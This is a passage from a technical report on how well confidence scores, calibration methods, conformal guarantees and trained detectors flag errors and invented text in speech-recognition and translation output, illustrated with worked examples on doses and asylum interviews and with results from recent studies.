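The best possible expected calibration error, 0, can still hide large errors because it is based on averages. Suppose a recogniser gives each of 10,000 words a confidence of 90%. Of these, 9,000 come from speakers of a common dialect, and 92% are right. The other 1,000 come from speakers of a rarer dialect, and only 72% are right. Overall, exactly 90% are right, so the expected calibration error is 0, even though the confidence scores for the rarer dialect are 18 percentage points too high.

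An average can hide overconfidence on pivotal words in the same way. Suppose a system assigns 99% confidence to each of 10,000 words. It is right on 99% of the 9,800 ordinary words but on only 90% of the 200 pivotal ones. The expected calibration error is less than 0.2 percentage points. If each pivotal word has L = 100c and r = 0.8, the system's 1% estimate of doubt is below the 1.25% threshold, so it flags none of them and leaves 20 errors. Flagging all 200 would have cost 200c and prevented losses of 1,600c.

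The remedy is to measure calibration separately for each type of pivotal word and each dialect, but this takes a lot of checked speech. If 1.25% of doses are wrong, a sample of 100 doses has a 28% chance of containing no errors. If 2.5% are wrong, the chance is still 8%. Finding no errors in 100 words is therefore weak evidence that the scores are safe to use.

Flagging by confidence can widen the accuracy gap between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that rejecting low-confidence cases raised average accuracy but mostly helped groups that already had high accuracy. For some of the groups with the lowest accuracy, the model's confidence tended to be higher when it was wrong than when it was right, so rejecting more cases made the remaining answers less accurate. For a dialect with this problem, the flags would mostly mark correct words.

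Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that the scores separate right words from wrong ones. If 0.5% of words are wrong, a system that gives every word a confidence of 99.5% is perfectly calibrated but cannot find a single error. Two other measures test this:

- The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong word gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.
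- The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision at every level of recall. When 0.5% of words are wrong, guessing scores only about 0.005, so this measure gives a better picture of how a detector copes with rare errors.

Real systems can do well on one measure and badly on another. Marashian and colleagues scored the doubt in one model's translations by how widely it spread probability across possible tokens. The expected calibration error was only 0.05, but the score for finding wrong tokens, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.13. An average error of five percentage points is also four times the 1.25% threshold for a dose. Alsamarneh and Alhussein's doubt scores ranked risky commands usefully, but the calibration error was between 0.56 and 0.59 in three of four test conditions. They recommend using such scores to choose which commands a person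 should review first, not as a fixed cut-off for automatic approval.

Overconfidence also makes a system's probabilities unreliable for estimating how many errors remain unflagged. Chow showed that under the optimal rule, the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone, without finding the errors. For a transcript, this amounts to adding up p for all the unflagged words to get the expected number of errors among them. Fukunaga and Kessell tested the method in simulations, in a paper that appears alongside Chow's in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). When their system had to estimate its probabilities from limited samples, the method drastically underestimated the real errors.

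### Why most flags will be false alarms

Even a useful detector will mostly flag correct words, because wrong ones are rare. Consider a hearing with 300 pivotal words, of which 0.5% are wrong. Suppose the detector has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it flags 5% of the correct words. Averaged over many such hearings, the counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
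| Wrong words | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Correct words | 14.9 | 283.6 | 298.5 |
| Total | 15.8 | 284.2 | 300 |

Precision is 0.9 ÷ 15.8, or 5.7%, so only about one flag in 18 marks a real error. Precision is this low because the 5% false-alarm rate applies to nearly 300 correct words, while the 60% recall applies to only one or two wrong ones. Checking all 20,000 words of a long hearing this way would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

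By the cost rule, such a detector is well worth having, even though a reader may reasonably feel that it is broken. With L = 100c and r = 0.8, the flags prevent an average loss of 72c per hearing and cost 15.8c. In general, flags are worth their cost when their precision is above c ÷ (L × r), which is 1.25% here. Asking about all 300 pivotal words without a detector would prevent a loss of 120c but cost 300c.

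This result depends on people still responding properly to flags. If frequent false alarms lead them to dismiss flags and they repair fewer than about 18% of the flagged errors, the detector does more harm than good.

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise precision to about 23%, so nearly one flag in four would mark a real error. Precision also rises when the transcript contains more errors. If 5% of the pivotal words were wrong, the original detector would reach 39% precision with the same recall and false-alarm rate. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little unless buyers know how common errors were in the test.

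### Guarantees that depend on who is speaking

A developer who doesn't trust the confidence scores can still set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a method that keeps an average loss below a chosen limit. Here the loss would be the miss rate, the share of wrong pivotal words that the system fails to flag. Applied to transcripts, the method has three steps:

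1. Collect n recordings and have experts mark every wrong pivotal word in the system's transcripts. This is the calibration sample.
2. For each possible threshold, work out the miss rate in each recording and take the average, counting a recording with no errors as zero.
3. Choose the threshold that flags the fewest words while satisfying

n/(n + 1) × average miss rate + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable average miss rate. The added 1/(n + 1) allows for the possibility that the system will miss every error in the next recording. With 99 recordings and α = 10%, the average miss rate in the sample must be no more than about 9.1%. With only nine recordings, it must be zero.

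The expected miss rate on the next recording is then at most 10%, even if the confidence scores are poor. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on marking every pixel of a growth in medical images of the gut. They calibrated on 1,000 images with a limit of 10%, and the miss rate averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

The guarantee covers the average miss rate, so the system can still miss the one wrong word in a particular hearing. Hearings with no wrong pivotal word also lower the average. In the example above, they would make up about 22% of the total, so the average miss rate in the others could be nearly 13%. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, so a poor detector can meet it by flagging almost everything.

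Controlling the combined loss from errors and questions would be more useful, but the basic method can't do that because it requires a loss that never rises as the system flags more words, and the loss from questions does rise. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some such cases if the method of choosing the threshold is stable, meaning roughly that one more example would barely change the result.

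Speakers who differ from the calibration sample are a more serious problem. The proof assumes that the recordings are exchangeable, meaning that the new recording could just as well have been any of those in the sample. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that this assumption may not hold in practice. Giovannotti (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions*, tested a related method on six language pairs and confirmed that it works best when the assumption holds.

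Suppose a developer calibrates a recogniser on speakers from Leeds and finds that flagging every word with more than 2% doubt catches 90% of the wrong pivotal words. An asylum office then uses it for Somali speakers of English over a poor phone line. If the recogniser is often confidently wrong about their speech, the same threshold might catch only half of the wrong pivotal words. The miss rate would then have risen from 10% to 50%, with nothing in the output to show it.

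Angelopoulos and colleagues give an upper limit on the miss rate when the new recording's distribution differs from those of the calibration recordings, but the limit quickly stops being useful. It is α plus the sum of the differences between the new recording's distribution and that of each calibration recording. With 1,000 calibration recordings, differences of 0.001 each add up to 1, which raises the limit from 10% to 110%.

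They also show how to correct for a known difference by giving more weight to calibration recordings that resemble the new one. This works only if the relationship between sound and words stays the same. It may not across dialects, where the same vowel can belong to different words. Weighting also can't make up for a dialect that is missing from the sample.

A mixed sample doesn't solve the problem by itself. If 95% of speakers have a miss rate of 8% and the other 5% have one of 48%, the average is 10% and the guarantee holds. Zerva and Martins (2023) found this kind of imbalance in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*. They predicted ranges for the quality scores that people would give translations, and used a conformal method so that 90% of the ranges would contain the true score. The ranges met that target overall, but the share containing the true score varied across language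 pairs and between good and bad translations. Calibrating each group separately evened out those shares.

Separate calibration requires enough checked examples from every group, and Zerva and Martins suggest that about 1,000 is reasonable for most purposes. The system must also identify the speaker's group correctly to choose the right threshold. For a dialect with no calibration sample, the developer has no tested threshold, so the system should warn users of this at the outset.

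## Laboratory tests of doubt signals in speech recognition

The cost rule needs an estimate of how likely each word is to be wrong. To test such estimates, researchers run a recogniser on speech with a known transcript, turn a confidence score or another signal into flags, and count how many flags fall on real errors. They often combine recall and precision in one number, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

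F1 is never more than twice the lower of precision and recall, so a detector can't score well by flagging almost nothing. With 90% precision and 10% recall, F1 is only 18%. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, although missing a wrong dose does far more harm than asking a needless question. It also tends to be higher when errors are more common, so scores from different recordings are hard to compare.

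### The recogniser's own scores

The signal that takes the least computation is the probability the recogniser gives each token as it transcribes. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested the word confidence scores supplied by nine recognisers, including Whisper and systems from Amazon and Google. The tests used 90 three-minute English recordings and, for each transcript, the threshold that gave the best F1. Even then, the recognisers' average F1 ranged from only 33% to 55%. Precision was between 41% and 55% and recall between 36% and 64%, so about half the flags marked correct words and about half the errors went unflagged.

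Real users would do worse, because nobody can find the best threshold for a recording without knowing where the errors are. Whisper's best threshold averaged 0.70 but varied widely between recordings. An accurate recogniser doesn't necessarily give good scores. AssemblyAI's recogniser had one of the lowest word error rates, 6%, but the worst F1, partly because its errors were rare. Its area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on how common errors are, was also only 0.78, compared with 0.87 for Amazon and Rev AI.

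Invented text can have high scores throughout. Whisper's filter for silence and noise removes text only if the model gives a high probability that nobody is speaking and a low average probability to the words it has written. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out that invented text often meets neither condition and so stays in the transcript. They ran Whisper large v3 on nearly 27,000 clips of street noise and other non-speech sounds, and the filter treated 87% of them as speech.

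### Training another model to score the words

Beam search makes raw scores misleading in another way. In the example of the slammed door, it may correctly choose "not" because the whole sentence then scores better, but the raw score of "not" stays at 0.46. A token that ranks second at its step can never score above 0.5.

Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, corrected for this with a very small model. Its inputs are the word's score and rank, the number of tokens in the word, and the total scores of the words before and after it. On audiobooks, the model cut the maximum calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst bin, from 17.9% to 8.2%. On recordings by American volunteers, which the recogniser handled very badly, the error fell only from 47% to 33%. Retraining the small model on 20,000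 of those volunteers' utterances reduced the error to 12%.

Better calibration didn't help separate right words from wrong ones, and on the audiobooks the area under the ROC curve fell slightly, from 0.93 to 0.90. Even 8.2% is far above the 1.25% threshold for a dose.

A larger model that listens to the audio again does much better at finding errors. Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, copied Whisper and replaced the layer that chooses the next token with one that produces a single number. The copy receives the recording and the finished transcript, and gives each word a confidence score. They trained it on about 1,700 hours of English speech and compared it with Whisper's token probabilities on nine test sets, using the area under the precision-recall curve for errors. Four of the results were:

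| Test set | Word error rate | Token probabilities | Retrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear English audiobooks | 2.6% | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Speeches in the European Parliament | 7.1% | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Dinner parties | 25.5% | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Portuguese audiobooks | 7.9% | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Guessing would score less than 0.03 on clear audiobooks, so 0.64 is a large improvement. The retrained copy also beat token probabilities in French and Italian, although it had learned only from English.

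Aggarwal and colleagues also tried a confidence model that uses Whisper's internal data and its competing hypotheses, the other complete sentences that beam search kept. That model beat token probabilities on the English and French sets but did worse on the Italian and Portuguese ones. The retrained copy needs only the audio and the text, so it can also check other companies' recognisers. On one commercial system's transcripts it scored 0.75, compared with 0.51 for the system's own confidence scores. However, running another large model takes extra time and computing power.

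### When two recognisers disagree

If one recogniser writes "did" and another writes "didn't", at least one is wrong. Disagreement also gives the reader an alternative wording, which a low confidence score doesn't. In *Pisets*, Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) compared Whisper large v3 with a smaller recogniser on seven Russian lectures. They also reran Whisper on the same audio, slowed to last a third longer.

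None of these comparisons reliably found more errors than Whisper's own token probabilities. Using those probabilities alone, Bondarenko and colleagues could catch 35% of the wrong words by marking about 5% of all words. That would help a journalist check an interview, but a court would still receive a transcript with nearly two-thirds of the wrong words unmarked.

Two recognisers can also make the same mistake. Barański and colleagues compared the phrases that seven recognisers invented and found that those from the original Whisper models were very similar to one another. Those from Nvidia's Parakeet were more distinctive, so Parakeet would probably be a better check on Whisper than another version of Whisper.

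### Words that are missing from the transcript

The studies by Kuhn, Jia and Bondarenko and their colleagues all leave out words that the recogniser dropped, because a missing word has no score. Kuhn and colleagues excluded 7,489 such words, nearly a fifth of all errors, judging by their average error rates. If a witness says "I did not see him" and the recogniser drops "not", these measures count no error, because the witness did say every word left in the transcript.

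A score may still give an indirect clue. When the door slammed, "see" got only 0.49 because "not" was competing with it. A flag on "see" that displayed the alternative "not see" would show the reader what might be missing. A second recogniser that transcribed "not" would also reveal the gap. None of the three studies measured how often either method would work. Aggarwal and colleagues mention earlier research that trained a model to estimate how many words are missing, but a count doesn't show whether "not" was one of them.

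### Reliable transcripts of children's speech

Some researchers have instead looked for utterances that are safe to accept without checking. Recognisers make many errors with children's speech because most of their training data comes from adults. In *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) used an original version of Whisper and one retrained on children's speech. They kept an utterance only if both versions produced exactly the same text. When children were reading aloud, the text also had to match the passage on the page. For conversation, GPT-5 also had to find no repeated or out-of-place words in the text.

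| Material | Utterances with an error before selection (original Whisper) | Utterances kept | Kept utterances with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch conversation | 52.6% | 40.5% | 2.6% |
| English conversation | 32.0% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| Dutch reading | 56.2% | 26.6% | 1.7% |
| English reading | 29.4% | 55.9% | 1.6% |

This is selective prediction with low coverage and low risk, meaning that the method accepts few transcripts but makes few errors in those it accepts. A person still has to transcribe the rest, which made up most of the conversational speech. The method also favours fluent speech because GPT-5 had instructions to reject repetitions and oddities. In an asylum interview, it would tend to accept simple answers and send halting ones to a person, which is probably appropriate.

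Even a poor recogniser is useful when the expected words are known. In *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026), Lathouwers and colleagues tested nine recognisers on Dutch children reading aloud, including recordings from noisy settings. The best one had a word error rate of 70% on a cleaned-up part of the noisy set. But its output matched the expected text exactly in 424 of the full set's 2,343 recordings, and the child had read something else in only three of those. Requiring three retrained recognisers to match the text removed those three mistakes, but it accepted only 5% of the correctly read recordings. A similar check could confirm that a police officer read out a standard caution, but it could not check the suspect's reply.

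These results offer some hope for other groups whose speech is often transcribed badly, but the evidence is indirect. None of the detector studies described here reports separate results by accent, for people with aphasia or for medical terms. The American volunteers' recordings suggest that scores can become much less reliable on unfamiliar speech. A wrong medical term may also not look unusual. The recogniser turned "Gurmukhi" into "Good monkey", two common English words, and a drug name could be replaced by ordinary words too.

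### Detecting inventions by Whisper

Jasiński and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of detectors for invented text. They used HALAS, the collection of difficult earnings-call clips in which annotators had marked words with no counterpart in the audio. Whisper large v3's transcripts contained invented text for 858 of the 3,611 clips. The test was whether each detector could identify those transcripts.

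| Detector | Needs the true transcript? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's built-in scores | No | 23.6% |
| Language model | No | 32.8% |
| Text features | No | 37.7% |
| Language model | Yes | 58.7% |
| Text features | Yes | 62.8% |
| Decoder states | No | 65.5% or 62.1% |
| Text features and decoder states combined | Yes | 68.3% |

Whisper's built-in scores are the average probability of its words, the probability that there was no speech, and a measure of repetition. Their F1 of 23.6% is lower than a detector would get by flagging every clip. The published results imply that roughly 15% of the test clips contained an invention, which would give such a detector an F1 of about 26%.

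The text features that need no true transcript include speaking rate, how unusual the wording is, and whether it contains a phrase that Whisper often invents. The most informative was the number of characters per second, since invented text can be too long for the time available. Another feature came from forced alignment, in which a program matches each written word to the best-fitting stretch of sound and scores the match. An invented word should match badly, but the alignment score had an area under the ROC curve of only 0.61, not far above guessing, possibly because the program has to place every word somewhere and a short word such as "the" can fit many sounds.

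The language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, did fairly well when it could compare Whisper's text with the true transcript, with an F1 of 58.7%. Without the transcript, its F1 fell to 32.8%. A newer model might do somewhat better, but the text alone can't show whether a witness said "I saw him" or "I saw him yesterday".

The decoder-state detector uses the long list of numbers that each layer of Whisper's decoder produces at every step to represent the audio and text so far. Jasiński and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise the patterns in these numbers that accompany inventions. The middle layers were the most informative, and the earliest and latest the least. Using the whole sequence also worked better than an older method, which uses one layer at the end of the transcript and had reached 53.1% on the same data.

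The paper gives two scores for this detector. Its text presents 65.5% as a test result, but the same figure appears in a table of cross-validation results, which are averages over five rounds of training on most of the clips and testing on the rest. The table for the separate test clips and the conclusion both give 62.1%. The difference is small, but the lower score puts the detector just behind the text features that use the true transcript instead of ahead of them.

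The combined detector has the highest F1, but nobody could use it in a hospital or a court because its text features measure how far Whisper's output differs from the true transcript, and having that transcript would make the detector unnecessary. Of the detectors in the table that could work in practice, the one based on decoder states is clearly the best. However, it needs access to Whisper's internal data, which a company that buys transcription as an online service may not have.

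The detector's flags would also be less precise in everyday use than on HALAS. On the test clips, 58.1% of its flags were right and it caught 66.7% of the inventions, which implies it wrongly flagged about 8% of the clips without inventions. If only 1.4% of clips contained an invention, as in the AphasiaBank audit, the detector would correctly flag about 93 out of 10,000 clips and wrongly flag about 790, so about one flag in ten would be right. Easier audio would probably cause fewer false alarms.

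### Why a single invented word is harder to catch

Jasiński and colleagues also compared which inventions the text, language-model and decoder-state detectors caught. All three caught 39% of them, mostly phrases of several words. All three missed 12%, almost all of them single function words such as "was" and "the". If the comparison used the test clips, as seems likely, that 12% is little more than a dozen clips. But every detector did worse on single-word inventions, which also supports the general pattern. The language model caught only 40% of these, the decoder-state detector 59% and the text features 67%.

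The language-model and text-feature detectors evidently received the true transcript, which contained the information needed to identify "was" as an error. The difficulty was deciding whether Whisper had produced the word without a corresponding sound or misrecognized a real one. A reader doesn't need that distinction, because a flag on a wrong "was" is useful in either case. The decoder-state detector's 59% is more relevant to everyday use because that detector had no true transcript.

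"Not" and "I" resemble the missed words. They are short, speakers often pronounce them weakly, and a sentence usually remains grammatical when one of them is wrong. An invented "not" would therefore probably be harder to detect than an invented sentence about metformin, but the study doesn't show this directly. Neither "not" nor "I" was among the inventions shared by all or nearly all the HALAS recognisers, and the missed clips may not have contained either word.

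The study also doesn't cover transcribing "did" as "didn't" or dropping "not". Neither error counts as an invention in HALAS, so a detector could get a perfect score on it without catching either.

Even a correct flag would apply to the whole clip, so a caseworker would know that something in the last few seconds was invented, but not that the problem was the word "not". The word may also be hard to find from the decoder's numbers. Averaging them over the clip separated good transcripts from bad ones better than looking for a peak, which suggests that an invention affects the whole sequence. For now, the absence of a flag near a "not" is weak evidence that the word is right.

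### Speech models newer than Whisper

Speech language models have also invented text in tests. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, Waldendorf, Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026) studied attention in Voxtral-3B and Qwen2-Audio. Attention weights determine how much each new token draws on each part of the audio and the earlier text. When a model transcribes correctly, some of these weights move steadily through the recording as the text progresses. When it invents text, they may fall back to the beginning of the audio.

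A simple classifier that detected invented text from the share of attention going to the audio reached an F1 of 64% for Voxtral on parliamentary speeches in four languages. The spread of the token probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty, reached 42%. On noisy phone calls, attention gave no advantage, and for Qwen2-Audio it did worse than token probabilities. The classifiers flagged between 67% and 79% of the phone utterances, although only 21% contained invented text.

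The detectors also failed when Waldendorf and colleagues moved them from transcription to speech translation, where they flagged more than 80% of the output. Training new detectors on translations raised F1 to 37% for Voxtral, but they caught only about 28% of the bad translations. A developer would therefore have to train and test a separate detector for each task.

Waldendorf and colleagues labelled most of their data automatically, using a combined score for wrong words and changed meaning. When they checked this method against human annotations, it found only 44% of the inventions. It would also tend to overlook short ones, because a single added "not" in a twenty-word sentence raises the word error rate by five percentage points, so the label would depend almost entirely on the meaning score. The F1 of 64% therefore mostly reflects performance on large inventions.

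Another way to get a doubt signal from a speech language model is to ask for one. In *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You*, Javadi, Dixit and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2-Audio whether its transcription of a noisy recording would be completely correct. Its answer was usually yes, even for recordings it transcribed badly. Giving it one good and one bad example helped only a little.

A small classifier attached to the model's audio encoder did much better, and it works before the model produces any text. It sorts recordings into four groups, from no errors to more than 30% of words wrong. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four groups, was 81%, compared with about 67% for token probabilities. On unfamiliar voices and noises, it still reached 78%. The loudness of the noise relative to the speech predicted errors poorly, with a macro-F1 of 58%, because the same noise can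 cause many errors in one sentence and none in another.

This signal could prompt a system to say "Please repeat that" before it acts on a badly heard answer. But Javadi and colleagues tested it on audiobook recordings with added noise, and it gives each recording a single label. If the model drops "not" from an otherwise perfect transcript of a twenty-word answer, the correct label is only "minor degradation".

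## Laboratory tests of doubt signals in translation

A translation model's probabilities are harder to read as a sign of doubt than a speech recogniser's, because a sentence can have many good translations while a recording usually has one correct transcript. A low probability may mean only that the model has several good words to choose from, such as "doctor" and "physician".

### When good wordings compete

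*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem in language models that answer multiple-choice questions. "Computer" and "PC" may both express the right answer, but probabilities have to add up to 1, so giving more probability to one wording leaves less for the other.

Suppose a witness says in Spanish that she was "asustada", and a translation model considers three English words. The numbers are invented.

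| Word | Probability | Right meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| frightened | 0.52 | Yes |
| scared | 0.40 | Yes |
| angry | 0.08 | No |

The model writes "frightened" with a probability of only 0.52, although it gave 0.92 to the right meaning. Suppose it also translates "intoxicado" as "intoxicated", the word that misled Willie Ramirez's doctors, with a probability of 0.95, because the wrong word looks familiar and no other word has a similar probability. A program that flags every word below 0.6 would flag "frightened" but not "intoxicated".

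Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, measure the competition as the probability of all wordings of an answer minus the probability of the one wording that counts. Here that is 0.92 − 0.52 = 0.40. They also show that competition cannot change a multiple-choice answer when it is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If the options were "frightened" and "angry", the gap would be 0.44, so "frightened" would be safe. But a flag depends on the score itself, so it can be wrong even when the choice of word is right. With a less favourable split, such as 0.31 and 0.30 for two wordings of the right meaning and 0.39 for "angry", the model would write "angry" despite giving the right meaning a total of 0.61.

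One remedy is to add up the probabilities of words that mean the same thing, but a program must first identify those words. *Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (Dinh and Niehues, 2025) uses a simpler correction that raises the model's confidence score wherever several options look viable. Across tasks that included translation and summarisation, this raised the correlation between the score and the quality of the whole output by 0.208 on average. But if a model gives "fifteen" and "fifty" similarly high probabilities, a correction that uses only the probabilities could hide a real doubt about a pivotal word.

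### Asking a model how sure it is

A language model can also state its confidence when asked. In principle this avoids the competition between synonyms, because the question is whether one particular word is right. Marashian and colleagues tested this on two open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, which had translated English texts into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian. Human annotators had already marked the errors. The researchers used five ways of asking each model for its confidence, in a separate prompt that did not reveal that the translation was its own. They compared the answers with two internal signals, the probability and entropy of each token. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over other tokens.

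| Signal | Average F1, Aya23 | Average F1, Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Random flags | 4% | 6% |
| Token probability | 12% | 12% |
| Entropy | 13% | 13% |
| A list of doubtful passages | 12% | 14% |
| A number from 0 to 1 for each word | 13% | 16% |
| One of six labels for each word, from "very uncertain" to "very certain" | 10% | 17% |
| A number for each token | 12% | 14% |
| One of the six labels for each token | 12% | 11% |

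For single languages, F1 ranged from 2% to 23%. Errors were rare in these translations, which keeps F1 low, but even the best methods flagged far more correct words than wrong ones or missed most of the errors. Stated confidence did about as well as the internal signals overall. Labels for each word worked best with Llama3-70B and worst with Aya23, so a developer would have needed to test methods on their model before choosing one.

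The stated and internal signals hardly agreed. Their rank correlation ran from −0.14 to 0.19, where 1 means that both rank the words in the same order of doubt and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. The signals may therefore catch different errors. If so, combining them would help, but Marashian and colleagues did not try this.

Two of their findings are a problem for flagging pivotal words. Both models gave their scores in steps of 0.1, and 97% of Aya23's word scores were multiples of 0.2. Scores in steps of 0.1 cannot fall between 90% and 100%, but the threshold for asking about a dose may be 98.75%. All the methods were also less precise on grammatical words, which include pronouns and "not", than on nouns, verbs and adjectives.

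Both models date from 2024. The results on newer models come from a different task, in which a strong model checks another system's translation.

### Detectors trained on marked errors

Researchers had already built smaller models for that task, known as word-level quality estimation. One of the best known, xCOMET (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023), was trained on translations in which people had marked the errors. It compares the source with the translation, gives the translation an overall score, and marks stretches of text as minor, major or critical errors. A hospital could run it on the output of any translation service, because it does not need access to the translation model.

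*Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared xCOMET with signals from inside translation models in 12 translation directions. One of these signals uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. The researchers scored the same translation ten times with different parts switched off and measured how much each word's score varied. In theory, a word with a good synonym will get a middling score every time, while the score of a word the model knows little about will vary widely.

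The table gives average precision, a version of the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would get a score equal to the share of words that people marked or changed.

| Signal | Wikipedia texts, six languages | Mixed texts, six directions | Social posts and medical abstracts, Italian and Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Token probability | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
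| Variation under dropout | 0.47 | Not tested | 0.26 |
| Marks from the larger xCOMET | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| The same model's underlying probabilities | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Another professional editor | Not tested | Not tested | 0.28 |

Variation under dropout beat token probability on both sets of texts where the researchers tried it. They could not use it on Aya23, which has no dropout layers.

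The two xCOMET rows come from the same model. Its ordinary marks are yes-or-no decisions. On the English–Italian Wikipedia texts, 51% to 60% of these marks were right, but they caught only 26% to 32% of the words that an editor had changed, so a reviewer who trusted the unmarked text would overlook most of the problems. Sarti and colleagues instead added up the probabilities that xCOMET gives to the three kinds of error and used the sum as a doubt score, which lets a developer choose a lower threshold and catch more errors. Users might not benefit even if the right words were marked. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) found in *Should I Share this Translation?* that xCOMET's highlights did not significantly improve people's decisions.

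The last row shows how much of the difficulty comes from the standard used for scoring. Professional editors often changed different words in the same text, partly because some changes were matters of taste. People should agree about pivotal errors, such as a wrong dose, more often than these figures suggest, because those errors are not matters of taste. None of the three sets has separate results for pivotal words.

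### Newer models as checkers

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, October 2026) tested much stronger language models, though no longer the latest ones. Three professional linguists independently marked the errors in 600 English–Russian translations chosen to be challenging. Two linguists' marks served as the standard, and the third's showed how well a person would do on the same test. Each model received brief instructions and two worked examples.

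| Checker | Recall | Precision | F1 | Recall of serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-XXL | 18.3% | 36.4% | 24.3% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.5% | 46.2% | 48.7% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro combined | 60.3% | 45.8% | 52.1% | 82.0% |
| Third expert | 46.8% | 44.3% | 45.5% | 65.3% |

These scores aren't comparable with the 2% to 23% from Marashian and colleagues, who counted single tokens in easier material, while Popov and colleagues gave credit for a mark that overlapped an expert's. But xCOMET's F1 was about half that of the newer models on the same test, so much of the improvement is real. The experts also agreed more about serious errors than about errors in general, as expected if pivotal errors are less open to dispute.

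The combined checker still missed 18% of serious errors. Its severity ratings also often differed from people's, and experts often differed among themselves. This matters for a system meant to flag only errors that could change a decision. The quality of the worked examples mattered too. In an earlier round with GPT-5.2, examples based on ordinary competition annotations produced a lower F1 (37.0%) than no examples (39.3%).

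Price is unlikely to be the obstacle. An expert cost almost five dollars per passage, the combined checker about 17 cents, and GPT-5.4 alone less than one cent.

An Apple study from the same month, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), had less favourable results. It tested four other models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5, on data from a 2025 translation competition. The models' marks matched those of human annotators with an F1 of 30% or 31%, compared with 45% between two humans. The paper also cites the competition's own results, in which the best automatic systems reached 9% to 13% when judged character by character, compared with 47% for people.

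Part of the disagreement comes from the models and the instructions, since Almaghout and colleagues gave no worked examples and switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in three of the four models. The data also matter. When Popov and colleagues ran their combined checker on three language pairs from the same competition, it scored close to a second human annotator, but both scored low, at 18.2% and 22.6% for English–Italian and 16.1% and 16.7% for English–Chinese. Matching a human annotator is a modest standard when people mark such different errors.

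Omissions remained hard to identify. On Chinese–English and English–German texts, two human annotators agreed on missing content with an F1 of 36%, and the four models' agreement with the humans ranged from 6% to 30%. A dropped "not" is an omission, although an unusually clear one.

Almaghout and colleagues also ran into a practical problem that could put a flag on the wrong word. They asked the models for each error's text and exact position, and at least 80% of the positions did not match the text. They worked around this by searching for the quoted words and taking the first match. If a statement contains "not" three times and the third is wrong, this method would flag the first. Numbering the words before the model sees them should avoid this.

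### Comparing several translations

Comparing answers instead of words also avoids the competition between synonyms. A system can translate the same sentence several times, with some randomness in word choice, and use each version to answer the pivotal question. If the question is "How many milligrams?", "she takes fifteen milligrams" and "her dose is fifteen milligrams" count as the same answer.

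Alsamarneh and Alhussein use a simple formula for the disagreement between samples, in their case of network commands:

U = −Σ p(a) log p(a) ÷ log K

K is the number of samples and p(a) is the share of samples with answer a. Two commands counted as the same only if every character matched, but for translations it makes more sense to group samples by their answers. If seven of ten translations have "fifteen" and three have "fifty", U is about 0.27. If all ten have different answers, U is 1.

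If all ten samples give the same answer, U is 0, whether the answer is right or wrong. Sampling shows how much a model's output varies, so it can only reveal an error that the model sometimes avoids. If a model writes the wrong dose 70% of the time, the chance that all ten samples contain the error is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If it writes the wrong dose 99% of the time, the chance is about 90%, and if it always does, even a thousand samples would all contain the error.

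In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) drew 128 translations of "The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair" from OPUS-MT, a family of freely available translation models. In Spanish, 43 of the 128 made the mechanic a woman. None did in Russian. Russian often keeps a masculine noun for a woman's profession, but a feminine verb could still have shown the mechanic's gender, and no sample had one. The uncertainty score for this sentence was 0.00. For the version with "he", which the model translated correctly, it was 0.33, so a system that used this score would have rated the wrong translation as more reliable than the right one.

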